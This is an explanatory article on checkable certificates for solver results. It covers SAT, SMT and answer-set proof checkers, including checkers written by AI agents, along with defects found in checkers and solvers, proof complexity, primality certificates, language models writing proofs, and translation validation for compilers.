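A solver can write DRAT and leave the hints to a second program such as drat-trim. Nobody has to trust that program, because wrong hints only lead the LRAT checker to reject the proof. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) used this method to prove that 2³¹ − 1 is not the product of two whole numbers between 2 and 2¹⁶ + 1. The DRAT proof was 2.8 MB and the LRAT proof 11.8 MB. The whole process, including a check by the formally verified program cake_lpr, took about five seconds. Drat-trim also drops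 unnecessary steps, so an LRAT proof can be shorter than the DRAT proof it came from. For the claim that no square equals 3 in 64-bit arithmetic, a DRAT proof of 41,746 bytes shrank to an LRAT proof of 18 bytes.

### VeriPB and proofs of optimality

VeriPB is a proof format and checker that uses linear inequalities instead of clauses. Each variable is 0 or 1, and ¬x stands for 1 − x, so the clause x ∨ ¬y becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, list its basic steps, known as cutting planes:

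- State that a literal is at least 0.
- Add positive multiples of known inequalities.
- Divide an inequality by a positive whole number and round everything up.
- Reduce any coefficient that is larger than the right-hand side to the value of the right-hand side.

The last two steps require an inequality with no negative coefficients. Cutting planes refute the four clauses as follows:

Clauses 1 and 2 add up to 2x ≥ 1. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives x ≥ 1. Clauses 3 and 4 add up to 2(1 − x) ≥ 1, which similarly gives 1 − x ≥ 1. The two results add up to 1 ≥ 2, which is false.

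As with the integer programs above, the rounding is essential. If fractions were allowed, x = y = 1/2 would satisfy all four inequalities.

Anders and colleagues see no reason to use VeriPB for a solver whose reasoning DRAT can express efficiently. VeriPB is useful for solvers that count, solve systems of equations or exploit symmetry. For symmetry, it has strengthening rules, which generalise RAT. To add a constraint that does not follow from the others, the proof supplies a witness, which is a list of changes to the variables. The proof must show that these changes turn any solution that violates the new constraint into one that satisfies it, without breaking another constraint or worsening the objective. In the RAT example, the witness is "set x to true". The same rule can introduce a new variable that is 1 exactly when some inequality holds.

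VeriPB can also prove that a solution is optimal. When a solver that minimises a cost finds a solution, the proof records it and adds the constraint that the cost must be lower. If the proof later derives a contradiction, no solution is better than the last one recorded.

Vandesande and colleagues give an example in which the cost is 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 6x₄ and the best known solution costs 7. Any better solution costs at most 6. Suppose the solver has also proved that if y₁ is true, x₁ or x₂ must be true, and that if y₂ is true, x₃ or x₄ must be true:

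(1 − y₁) + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1
(1 − y₂) + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1

Adding 3 times the first inequality to 5 times the second gives

3(1 − y₁) + 5(1 − y₂) + 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ + 5x₄ ≥ 8

The cost limit means the four x terms sum to at most 6, so 3(1 − y₁) + 5(1 − y₂) ≥ 2. Dividing by 5 and rounding up gives (1 − y₁) + (1 − y₂) ≥ 1. So at least one of y₁ and y₂ is false in any better solution, and the solver can abandon every branch in which both are true.

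Writing such proofs usually adds little to the solving time, but checking them can take far longer than solving. Vandesande and colleagues added VeriPB proofs to a leading solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying a set of clauses while minimizing an objective. Writing the proofs slowed the solver by a median of 19%, although a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long. VeriPB checked 485 of the 695 proofs within its limits of ten hours and 64 GB of memory, and the median check took about 43 times as long as solving. Vandesande and colleagues considered the checking too slow for practical use.

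The solver in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* did better. Its median slowdown was 10.7%, and the median check took about six times as long as solving. Both experiments used versions of VeriPB from before 2026. The latest version is a complete rewrite, according to the PB26 competition, a contest for solvers that work with such inequalities.

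### Proof sizes and checking times

The best-known refutations are enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured with two colours, some a, b and c of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof was 200 terabytes. In 2017 Heule solved a similar colouring problem by finding the fifth Schur number, with a proof of 2,000 terabytes.

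Most certificates are far smaller. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (Bright, Keita and Stevens, 2025) reports two large proofs from a mathematical search. One was 3.6 GiB and took 3.2 hours to check, while solving took about 1.7 hours on average. The other was 1.6 GiB and took 0.9 hours to check, after about half an hour of solving.

Competitions limit the size of proofs and the time for checking them. At the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, most solvers had one hour of processor time, and a proof could be at most 100 GB. VeriPB and CakePB then had five hours to check it. VeriPB first translates the proof into a more restricted format, and CakePB, which is formally verified, checks the result against the original formula.

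The 2026 SAT Competition requires every solver in the Main track to write a proof when it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable (SAT Competition, *Output Format*). Entrants choose between several proof checkers, including VeriPB. The organisers disqualify a solver if its chosen checker finds a proof incorrect (SAT Competition, *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*).

A checker can avoid storing a huge proof by checking each step while the solver is still running. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), a post by a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, announces the first formally verified checker of this kind for solvers that run on many machines and share the clauses they learn. But if nobody keeps the proof, a later user has nothing to check.

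### Checkers written by AI agents

SMT solvers extend SAT with theories such as arithmetic, and program verifiers depend on them. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into SMT queries. It accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. A user therefore has to trust z3, a large program in which researchers have found dozens of bugs that produce wrong answers.

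To remove this need, Philipp had AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, write checkers for SAT, SMT and answer-set proofs. For each kind of certificate, the agents wrote a specification, a soundness proof and a slow reference checker in Isabelle. For all but one kind, they then wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. They produced 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the fast checkers. A human decided what to build and reviewed about 5,000 lines of specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs.

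An SMT certificate has to justify steps that use the meaning of the symbols. Suppose a query asserts that a = b, that a has some property p, and that b does not have it. The certificate adds a clause stating that if a = b, then p holds for both or for neither, and propagation then derives the contradiction. For linear arithmetic, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality, as in Farkas's lemma. The format excludes RAT steps, which are unsound here because changing a literal such as x > 0 to true could contradict another literal, such as x < 0.

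The agents modified z3 to write these certificates. When z3 cannot justify a step, it writes a hole, and any proof that depends on a hole fails.

Answer-set programming describes a problem by rules of the form "h holds if b₁ to bₙ hold". An answer set is a collection of facts that obeys the rules and in which no fact depends on circular support. If the only rules for a and b are "a if b" and "b if a", neither can hold. In a search for attacks on a security protocol, the lack of an answer set means that no attack exists within the limits of the search. A certificate that no answer set exists combines RUP steps with steps that exclude circular support. A modified version of clingo, a widely used solver, writes such certificates and takes about 16% longer to solve problems than the original.

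Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the 3,726 SMT queries from 20 Rust packages, and the other 16, which involved fixed-width numbers, passed a separate check. Certification took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the packages. For answer sets, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs, and only 31 runs that should have produced a valid proof did not.

The SMT result does not predict success on other people's code, because seventeen of the packages were examples from Philipp's own tutorial or tests that an agent had written. The other three were the fast checkers. Including them matters because Verus had relied on z3 to verify them, so without certificates their correctness would have depended on the solver they were meant to check.

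Formal verification did not make the SAT checker slow. Philipp compared it with other LRAT checkers on proofs of between 10 MB and 4.6 GB:

| Existing checker | Verified? | Speed of the agents' checker in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-trim | No | About the same on one thread; 0.38 of the time on eight |
| lrat-check | No | About 12 times faster |
| cake_lpr | Yes | About 8 times faster |

The comparison with cake_lpr covers only the 29 proofs of up to 150 MB. It also favours the new checker because cake_lpr's guarantee extends to its machine code, whereas users of the new checker have to trust the Rust compiler. All the timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

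### Defects in checkers and solvers

Comparisons with the new checkers and other tools revealed defects in three existing proof checkers. Each of them accepted a "refutation" of a satisfiable formula:

- lrat-check accepts an empty clause with no hints. It therefore accepts a one-line refutation of x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ y, although setting y to true satisfies both.
- lrat-trim can treat the clause x ∨ ¬x, which is always true, as if it forced a value.
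- drat-trim reads a number that starts with zero in base eight. It takes the literal −010 to mean −8 and finds a contradiction between variables 8 and 10.

As with LEDA's matching checker, such gaps matter most when the prover is optimized to get its proofs accepted. The empty clause without hints would be easy to exploit, because only the step number in that line depends on the formula.

Philipp also found defects in five solvers. Four of them (z3, Boolector, Bitwuzla and clasp, the search engine inside clingo) wrongly reported satisfiable problems as unsatisfiable. For example, z3 reported that there is no subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} such that B contains 0 and B ∪ B has four elements, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. The same defect in clasp also made it report a wrong optimum.

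Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the clasp maintainers had fixed both errors reported to them, and the z3 maintainers had fixed two of three. No one had answered the drat-trim report.

### From the question to the formula

The fifth solver, Sundance, produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. Scripts for SMT solvers can make temporary assumptions and later withdraw them. Philipp's test script assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2, which is satisfiable on its own. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and answered "unsatisfiable". The verified LRAT checker accepted its proof because x = 1 and x = 2 contradict each other.

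A checked refutation establishes only that one formula has no solution. Users usually want to answer a different question, such as whether a program can fail, and someone has to translate that question into a formula. If the translation adds a constraint that the question did not include, the formula may have no solution even though the program can fail.

Kirsch points out that this problem mainly affects negative answers. If a solver finds inputs that make a program fail, the user can confirm the failure by running the program on them, even if the translation contains mistakes. The user can't do this when the solver reports that no such inputs exist. A certificate removes the need to trust the solver, but the user must still trust the translation.

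Kirsch's system, which AI agents also wrote, translates programs into machine instructions, then into logic and finally into clauses. To test one translator, it ran the original and the translated program and compared the results. The comparison missed an error that made multiplication behave like addition, because the interpreter for the original program contained the same error. A manual audit found the error. Kirsch also sent questions through two independently derived translations, which agreed on all 78 questions in one test set. This agreement is good evidence that the translations are correct, but they could still share a mistake.

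Mathematical searches have the same gap. Bright and colleagues looked for pairs of 10-by-10 Latin squares, grids in which every row and column contains each of ten symbols once. To shorten the search, they added constraints that exclude symmetric copies of solutions, which they justified with proofs on paper. Each time the solver found a pair, they added a clause to exclude it, and their checker accepted these clauses without checking them. The certificate covers neither the constraints nor these clauses. Two earlier searches without SAT solvers found the same number of solutions, which is separate evidence that the encoding is right.

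Mistakes can also occur after the check. In Kirsch's system, the adapter that ran drat-trim looked for the word "VERIFIED" in its output. Because drat-trim prints "NOT VERIFIED" when a proof fails, the adapter counted every proof as a success. A test with a deliberately false refutation of a satisfiable formula exposed the error, which valid proofs could never have done. Philipp found a similar weakness in an early version of the agents' own checkers: a modified program that printed "verified" for every proof it rejected still passed verification. The agents then extended the verification to the code that chooses the verdict.

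Verified encodings ensure that part of the translation from question to formula is correct. For queries about numbers with a fixed number of bits, Philipp's agents wrote a program that replaces each number with Boolean variables for its bits and each operation with clauses. They proved in Isabelle that the resulting clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when the original query is. One theorem covers the steps from the query to the LRAT check, so users no longer have to trust the translation into clauses, which Kirsch's system still required.

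Another method checks each translation separately. For the last stage of Verus's translation, a program recomputes the query from Verus's internal record and compares it with the one that z3 received. The SMT checkers then certify exactly that text. The comparison program reported full success throughout its development, but four of six independent reviews found faults in it. In one review, reviewers constructed a false query that passed every check because two parsers read the same symbol differently.

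The earlier stages, from Rust code to Verus's internal record, remain unverified. Philipp knows of three errors in these stages that let Verus accept a false statement about a program. Certificates cannot reveal them, because the query that reaches z3 really is unsatisfiable.

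## Why showing that something exists is easier than ruling it out

A satisfying assignment takes one bit per variable, while many refutations take up megabytes or gigabytes. Part of this gap comes from the proof formats that solvers use. Whether the rest is unavoidable is a central open question in complexity theory.

### NP and coNP

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every yes answer has a short certificate, meaning one whose length and checking time are polynomial in the length of the input. The question is in coNP if every no answer has one. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment certifies a yes. Nobody knows whether it is also in coNP, which would require every unsatisfiable formula to have a short refutation.

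In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system as a polynomial-time checker that accepts at least one proof for every unsatisfiable formula and none for any satisfiable formula. DRAT and VeriPB fit this definition. Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system has polynomial-length refutations of all unsatisfiable formulas exactly when NP = coNP. If such a system exists, satisfiability is in coNP, and so is every other problem in NP, because each translates into satisfiability. Conversely, if NP = coNP, unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates by definition, and the program that checks them is the proof system.

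Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. But proving only that P ≠ NP would not settle whether short refutations exist. After a week of AI-generated results in complexity theory, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", but none has appeared yet.

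### The pigeonhole formula

If there are n holes and n + 1 pigeons, the pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves. To write the problem as a formula, take one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, true if that pigeon sits in that hole. One clause for each pigeon requires it to sit somewhere. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause forbids both from sitting there.

A formula stating that 50 pigeons can be placed in 50 holes, with no two sharing a hole, has a satisfying assignment that is 2,500 bits long. With a 51st pigeon, the formula has 2,550 variables and 63,801 clauses, and no assignment satisfies it.

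Resolution combines two clauses that contain opposite literals, such as x ∨ C and ¬x ∨ D, into a new clause, C ∨ D. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of every resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formula grows exponentially with the number of holes. A modest number of resolution steps can replace each RUP step, so this exponential growth also applies to the proofs of a solver that only learns clauses. A clause can express that at least one of its literals is true, but the natural argument that the formula is unsatisfiable compares the number of pigeons with the number of holes.

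Cutting planes can add up totals. Take three pigeons and two holes. Let a, b and c be 1 if pigeons 1, 2 and 3 sit in the first hole, and let d, e and f be the same for the second. The constraints for the first hole are those of the matching in a triangle (a + b ≤ 1, b + c ≤ 1 and a + c ≤ 1), so adding, halving and rounding down again gives a + b + c ≤ 1. The second hole similarly gives d + e + f ≤ 1, so the six variables add up to at most 2. But each pigeon must sit somewhere:

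a + d ≥ 1, b + e ≥ 1 and c + f ≥ 1

The same six variables therefore add up to at least 3, which is a contradiction.

The method extends to any number of pigeons. Suppose the proof has shown for some hole that x₁ + … + xₖ ≤ 1. Add k − 1 times this inequality to the k constraints that pair the next pigeon with each earlier one:

k(x₁ + … + xₖ₊₁) ≤ 2k − 1

Dividing by k and rounding down gives x₁ + … + xₖ₊₁ ≤ 1. Each pigeon after the second requires one rounding step per hole, so 51 pigeons and 50 holes require 2,450 rounding steps.

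Whether this formula has a short certificate thus depends on the proof system. Resolution also has short refutations of it if the proof can introduce new variables, as RAT steps allow. Haken's theorem is about resolution and leaves open whether some formulas are hard for every proof system.

Stronger rules do not always make refutations shorter. One system extends resolution with equations about whether sums are odd or even, yet it still requires exponentially long refutations for a variant of the pigeonhole formula that writes each pigeon's hole in binary. Conneryd's *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) describes Braun's recent AI-assisted proof of this result. For the strongest standard systems, nobody has shown that any formula needs a proof of more than polynomial length. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026)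 lists general Frege systems, whose rules resemble those of textbook propositional logic, among the systems without such a bound.

### Random formulas

The pigeonhole formula has a regular structure that a clever proof can exploit. Random formulas lack such structure. Consider formulas with n variables and 6n clauses, each with three randomly chosen literals. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

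2ⁿ × (7/8)⁶ⁿ ≈ 0.898ⁿ

For 100 variables this is about 0.00002, so almost every such formula is unsatisfiable. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that almost all of them also need resolution refutations of at least (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses, for some fixed ε > 0. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) contains a version of this theorem with a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean.

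*Random CNFs are Hard for Cutting Planes* (2017) proves an exponential lower bound on refutation length for cutting planes when clause width grows slowly with the number of variables, so being able to count does not always give short refutations. Conneryd added a lower bound in October 2026 for a restricted Frege system that can also count remainders. ChatGPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT-6.1 Sol conceived most of the proofs. However, *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) shows that a stronger system has short refutations of random formulas once they have enough clauses.

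Two AI-generated algorithms recently changed what is known about the worst case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the widely held belief that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes time 2^(δn) for some fixed δ > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and Anthropic formalised the result in Lean. OpenAI independently proved a similar result. A complete record of such an algorithm's run can serve as a refutation of an unsatisfiable formula, and for large enough random formulas this record is shorter than any resolution refutation. Its length is still far more than polynomial, so whether NP equals coNP remains open.

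OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help with real formulas either. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants in its proof and found that, with at most a few clauses per variable, the proven running time beats trying all assignments only if the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

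### Prime numbers

For some questions, both answers have short certificates, even though proving one of them seems to require ruling out a huge number of possibilities. A number is composite if it has a factor other than 1 and itself, and any such factor is a certificate. A certificate that a number is prime has to rule out all such factors. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate.

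Pratt's certificate for 23 has three lines:

23: base 5, 22 = 2 × 11
11: base 2, 10 = 2 × 5
5: base 2, 4 = 2 × 2

For the first line, the checker divides powers of 5 by 23 and looks at the remainders. The exponents are 22 and the results of dividing 22 by each of its prime factors:

5²² leaves 1
5¹¹ leaves 22
5² leaves 2

When divided by 23, 5²² must leave remainder 1, and 5¹¹ and 5² must not. These tests show that the powers 5¹, 5², …, 5²² leave 22 different remainders. If two were equal, some power of 5 smaller than 5²² would leave 1, and then 5¹¹ or 5² would too. None of these remainders shares a factor greater than 1 with 23, because each can be multiplied by a power of 5 to get a number that leaves remainder 1. Since there are 22 different remainders, they include every number from 1 to 22, so 23 is prime.

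The certificate continues with 11 and then 5 because the argument requires 2 and 11 to be prime. The checker accepts 2 without proof. Without the recursion, a prover could get a composite number accepted. For 15, it could choose base 4 and falsely list 14 as a prime factor of 14. Both tests would then pass, because 4² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 15, so 4¹⁴ does too, while 4¹ leaves 4.

Pratt's certificates are short, with a length of at most about d² for a number with d digits. They are hard to find because the prover has to subtract 1 from the number and factor the result, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for large numbers in general.

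Elliptic-curve certificates avoid this problem. An elliptic curve modulo N consists of the solutions to an equation y² = x³ + ax + b, where only remainders on division by N matter, and one extra point O. Points on the curve can be added, with O acting as zero. If N is prime, the number of points is close to N but varies with a and b. The prover can therefore try different curves until it finds one whose number of points, m, is a large prime q multiplied by factors that are easy to find.

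The certificate lists the curve, a point P, and the numbers m and q. The checker confirms that q is larger than (N^(1/4) + 1)², that adding P to itself m times gives O, and that adding it m/q times does not. A gcd computation extends the last test to every prime factor of N. If N were composite, it would have a prime factor r no larger than √N. Modulo r, the curve would have at most (√r + 1)² points, which is fewer than q. But the tests imply that it would have at least q points, so N must be prime. The certificate then proves that q is prime in the same way, repeating the process until the numbers are small enough to check directly.

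Shafi Goldwasser, who later helped propose self-proving models, introduced this kind of certificate with Joe Kilian in 1986. In 2023 Andreas Enge used a faster version to prove that the number written as 86,453 ones is prime.

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for primality. A user can in principle run this test instead of asking for a certificate, but certificates remain useful because checking one is much faster. When the number of digits doubles, the fastest proven variants of the test take roughly 64 times as long, while checking an elliptic-curve certificate takes only about 8 times as long.

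Primality also shows how much a specialised certificate can save. The DRAT proof that 2³¹ − 1 is not the product of two numbers between 2 and 2¹⁶ + 1 took Kirsch's system 2.8 MB. Pratt's method proves that the same number is prime, which is a stronger claim, in about 100 characters. The first line uses base 7 and the factorisation

2³¹ − 2 = 2 × 3² × 7 × 11 × 31 × 151 × 331

and the remaining lines cover only primes up to 331.

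### Factors, constructions and counterexamples

A certificate can show that a number is composite without giving a factor. For example, 2¹⁴ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. If 15 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 15 is composite. Finding the factors of a large number is much harder than computing such a remainder, but checking them takes one multiplication.

Cook's *New RSA number factored* (2026) reports that Eric Lu announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two large primes published as a challenge. Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asks whether Lu really used only "good old pencil and paper". The factorisation is equally certain either way, because PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) gives the larger factor in full and anyone can divide RSA-260 by it.

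Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 with Anthropic's Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors. It is easy to check them partially by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

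AI systems have found other kinds of existence witness. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on language models, found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. A checker only has to compare the distances between 175,528 pairs of points. The arrangement proves that 593 spheres fit, but it gives no upper limit on how many can fit.

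A counterexample is also an existence witness. In 2021 Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning to find a 19-vertex graph that disproves a conjecture about the size of a graph's largest matching and one of its eigenvalues. The checker must confirm that this graph's largest matching is small enough, and an odd-set cover can prove that it is.

Ruling something out usually takes a longer argument than showing that it exists. In October 2026, OpenAI proved, by exhibiting a method, that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 operations. In November it proved that no method does better, which required an argument covering every possible method. Aaronson considered the November result the bigger shock, because he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

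### Refutations written token by token

A language model that reports only that a formula is unsatisfiable gives the user nothing to check. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables. The models had to return a satisfying assignment, or empty lists if none existed. Most models' accuracy fell to about 10% on formulas near the density at which half of random formulas are satisfiable, although DeepSeek R1 did much better. In one example, R1 and GPT-4o wrongly declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Requiring a refutation would have exposed the mistake, because a satisfiable formula has no valid refutation.

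A model trained on solver records is not necessarily tested on refutation either. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a solver's steps, but every satisfiability formula in the tests had a solution. They found that whether a model continued or backtracked could depend on how it had reached a position in the search, although only the position matters. This weakness could also affect long refutations. Preventing the model from reading its earlier decisions removed the dependence.

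ProofGrid is a more direct test of proof writing. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on 15 tasks that involve writing, checking or completing proofs. Most tasks use a small language for natural deduction, a system of ordinary propositional reasoning. The problems involve no subject knowledge, and problems and proofs fit on a few pages. ProofGrid excludes satisfiability problems because a model could pass them to a solver. A program checks each proof for the first substantive error but tolerates small deviations in notation.

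They report these scores on two proof-writing tasks, PL1-PW and PL3-PW:

| Model | Released | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 (preview) | PL1-PW | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | PL1-PW | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | August 2025 | PL1-PW | 49% |
| o3 | April 2025 | PL3-PW | 22% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | PL3-PW | 6% |

The release date explains little of the variation among these models. All five are more than a year old, and models have since become much better at mathematics, so current models would probably score higher. The hardest tasks in ProofGrid, some of which no model solved, require reasoning about a whole combinatorial structure or assembling a proof from many low-level steps.

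Many models wrote proofs with errors that they could recognise when shown the same step in isolation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often chose a sound strategy but made mistakes executing it. For a self-proving model, these mistakes have the same effect as a bad strategy, because the checker rejects a proof with even one invalid step.

Solver-style refutations are far longer than ProofGrid's proofs. At roughly three characters per token, the two factors of RSA-896 take about 90 tokens. Kirsch's 2.8 MB DRAT proof would take about 900,000 tokens, and the LRAT version about four million. The 3.6 GiB proof by Bright and colleagues would take about 1.3 billion tokens, which would take five months to write at 100 tokens per second.

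Current systems can produce enough output to write the smaller of these proofs. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens while finding its satisfiability algorithm. Although a model can discard mistakes it makes while searching, its final refutation must be correct throughout. If a model makes one fatal error per million tokens on average, it would complete the DRAT proof without error about 40% of the time, the LRAT proof about 2% of the time, and the largest proof almost never. A model that can run code can instead call a solver and submit the solver's proof file.

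## Checking a compiler's output instead of the compiler

A compiler translates the source code that people write into a program that a processor can run, and rewrites the code along the way to make it faster. A mistake in the compiler can silently turn a correct program into a faulty one.

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation a compiler produces instead of proving the compiler correct for every program it might receive. They argued that a proof of the compiler is extremely complex and must be redone after even a minor change to the compiler. In their tool, built for a compiler from the language SIGNAL to C, an analyser compares the source and target programs and produces either a proof that the target is correct or an example run on which the two differ. A proof checker, simple enough to be almost "verifiable by inspection", then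 checks the proof. The analyser is an untrusted prover, and its proof is the certificate. Philipp recently used the same method to check the last stage of Verus's translation.

### Refinement

The two programs do not have to behave identically. LLVM, an open-source framework behind many compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift, leaves the results of some operations undefined, which gives it more freedom to optimise. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, allows the program to do anything. Other operations produce poison, a marker that spreads through later arithmetic. An addition with a "no signed wrap" flag, for example, returns poison if it overflows. Poison causes immediate undefined behaviour only where an operation requires a real value, such as a branch condition.

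A correct translation is therefore a refinement of the source, which means that it can be more defined than the source but not less. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give three rules that must hold for every input:

- If the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return poison or any value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
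- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe a rewrite in LLVM that broke the last rule. It changed the order in which a program adds four signed 8-bit numbers, each between −128 and 127:

Source: ((a + b) + c) + d
Target: (a + c) + (b + d)

The target is faster because a vector instruction can compute a + c and b + d at the same time. But LLVM kept the "no signed wrap" flag on the new additions. If a and c are 100 and b and d are −100, the source computes 0, then 100, then 0. The target computes 100 + 100, which overflows, and returns poison.

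The fix was to drop the flag from the target, so that its additions wrap around. Then 200 becomes −56, −200 becomes 56, and their sum is 0. With wraparound, the order of additions never affects the result, so the target agrees with the source whenever the source returns an ordinary value. When the source returns poison, the target may return any value. The rewrite without the flag is therefore valid.

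### Searching for a counterexample

Alive2, the tool that found this error, translates both functions into logic and uses the SMT solver z3 to search for an input that violates refinement. It records each intermediate value with a flag that is true if the value is poison.

Take another LLVM rewrite, which replaced "if x then y, else false" with "x and y". The two have the same truth table, but they treat poison differently. Let p and q be the poison flags of x and y. The source returns poison if p is true, or if x and q are both true. The target returns poison if p or q is true. One of Alive2's queries asks for an input on which the target returns poison and the source does not:

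(p ∨ q) ∧ ¬(p ∨ (x ∧ q))

The solver can return p false, q true and x false. On this input y is poison. The source returns false without using y, but the target returns poison. For the reverse rewrite, the query is (p ∨ (x ∧ q)) ∧ ¬(p ∨ q), which has no solution. Alive2 runs similar queries for immediate undefined behaviour, ordinary values and memory. If none of these queries has a solution, it reports that the rewrite seems correct.

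A counterexample shows that a rewrite is invalid by giving an input on which it fails. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, recommends reading one by starting from the input values and working through both functions by hand. Showing that a rewrite is valid requires a proof that no counterexample exists, but Alive2 returns only the solver's verdict. Users must therefore trust the solver, z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six errors that could produce wrong answers. They must also trust Alive2's own 23,000 lines of code and LLVM's parser.

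Alive2 has nevertheless been very useful for finding bugs. Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 bugs, although LLVM normally passes these tests. Many of the tests only look for an expected pattern in the optimised code, whereas Alive2 checks whether that code means the same as the original. In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues used a more precise model of memory to find 21 bugs.

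Three limits restrict what Alive2 can prove:

- **Timeouts.** The solver turns arithmetic into Boolean circuits, which makes multiplication and division expensive. If division rounds down, (x ÷ y) × y is never larger than x, but Alive2 could not confirm this for 32-bit numbers in two hours.
- **Fixed widths.** Each query is about numbers with a particular number of bits. The claim that x contains at most 32 ones is true for every 32-bit number but not for every 64-bit number.
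- **Bounded loops.** Alive2 copies the body of a loop a fixed number of times and ignores later iterations. It missed one known bug because the loop had to run about 65,000 times.

On real programs, these limits and missing features leave most rewrites undecided. When Lopes and colleagues compiled the database SQLite, Alive2 compared about 12,200 pairs of functions before and after optimisation. It proved 2,314 correct and found 38 violations. Another 2,102 timed out, and 7,543 used features that Alive2 did not support at the time.

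### What a compiler could add

Program equivalence is undecidable, so no validator can settle every case. The compiler applies each rewrite for a reason, but it usually outputs only the new program, so the validator has to search for a proof that the two programs are equivalent.

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a certificate that a compiler could emit, called a simulation relation. It pairs points in the source with points in the target and lists equations that hold between their variables. Suppose a loop stores g × i + 3 at position i of an array, for i = 0, 1, 2, ... The compiler replaces the multiplication with a running total r, which starts at 3 and grows by g in each iteration. The simulation relation pairs the starts of the two loop bodies, with the equation r = g × i + 3.

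The checker confirms that this is true at the start, when i = 0 and r = 3. In each iteration, i becomes i + 1 and r becomes

r + g = g × i + 3 + g = g × (i + 1) + 3

The equation therefore still holds however many times the loop runs. The check also requires that writing to the array does not change g.

Necula's validator for the GNU C compiler infers these relations, so the compiler needs no changes. It made compilation four times slower, and for some optimisations it raised false alarms in about 10% of functions. In Crellvm (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2018), the compiler instead emits proofs and a formally verified checker tests them, so the proofs do not have to be trusted, like the hints in an LRAT proof.

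CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, uses validation for some of its steps. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, explains that an unverified step followed by a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified step, provided the compiler reports an error whenever the validator rejects. But the compiler may then fail on a program it had translated correctly.

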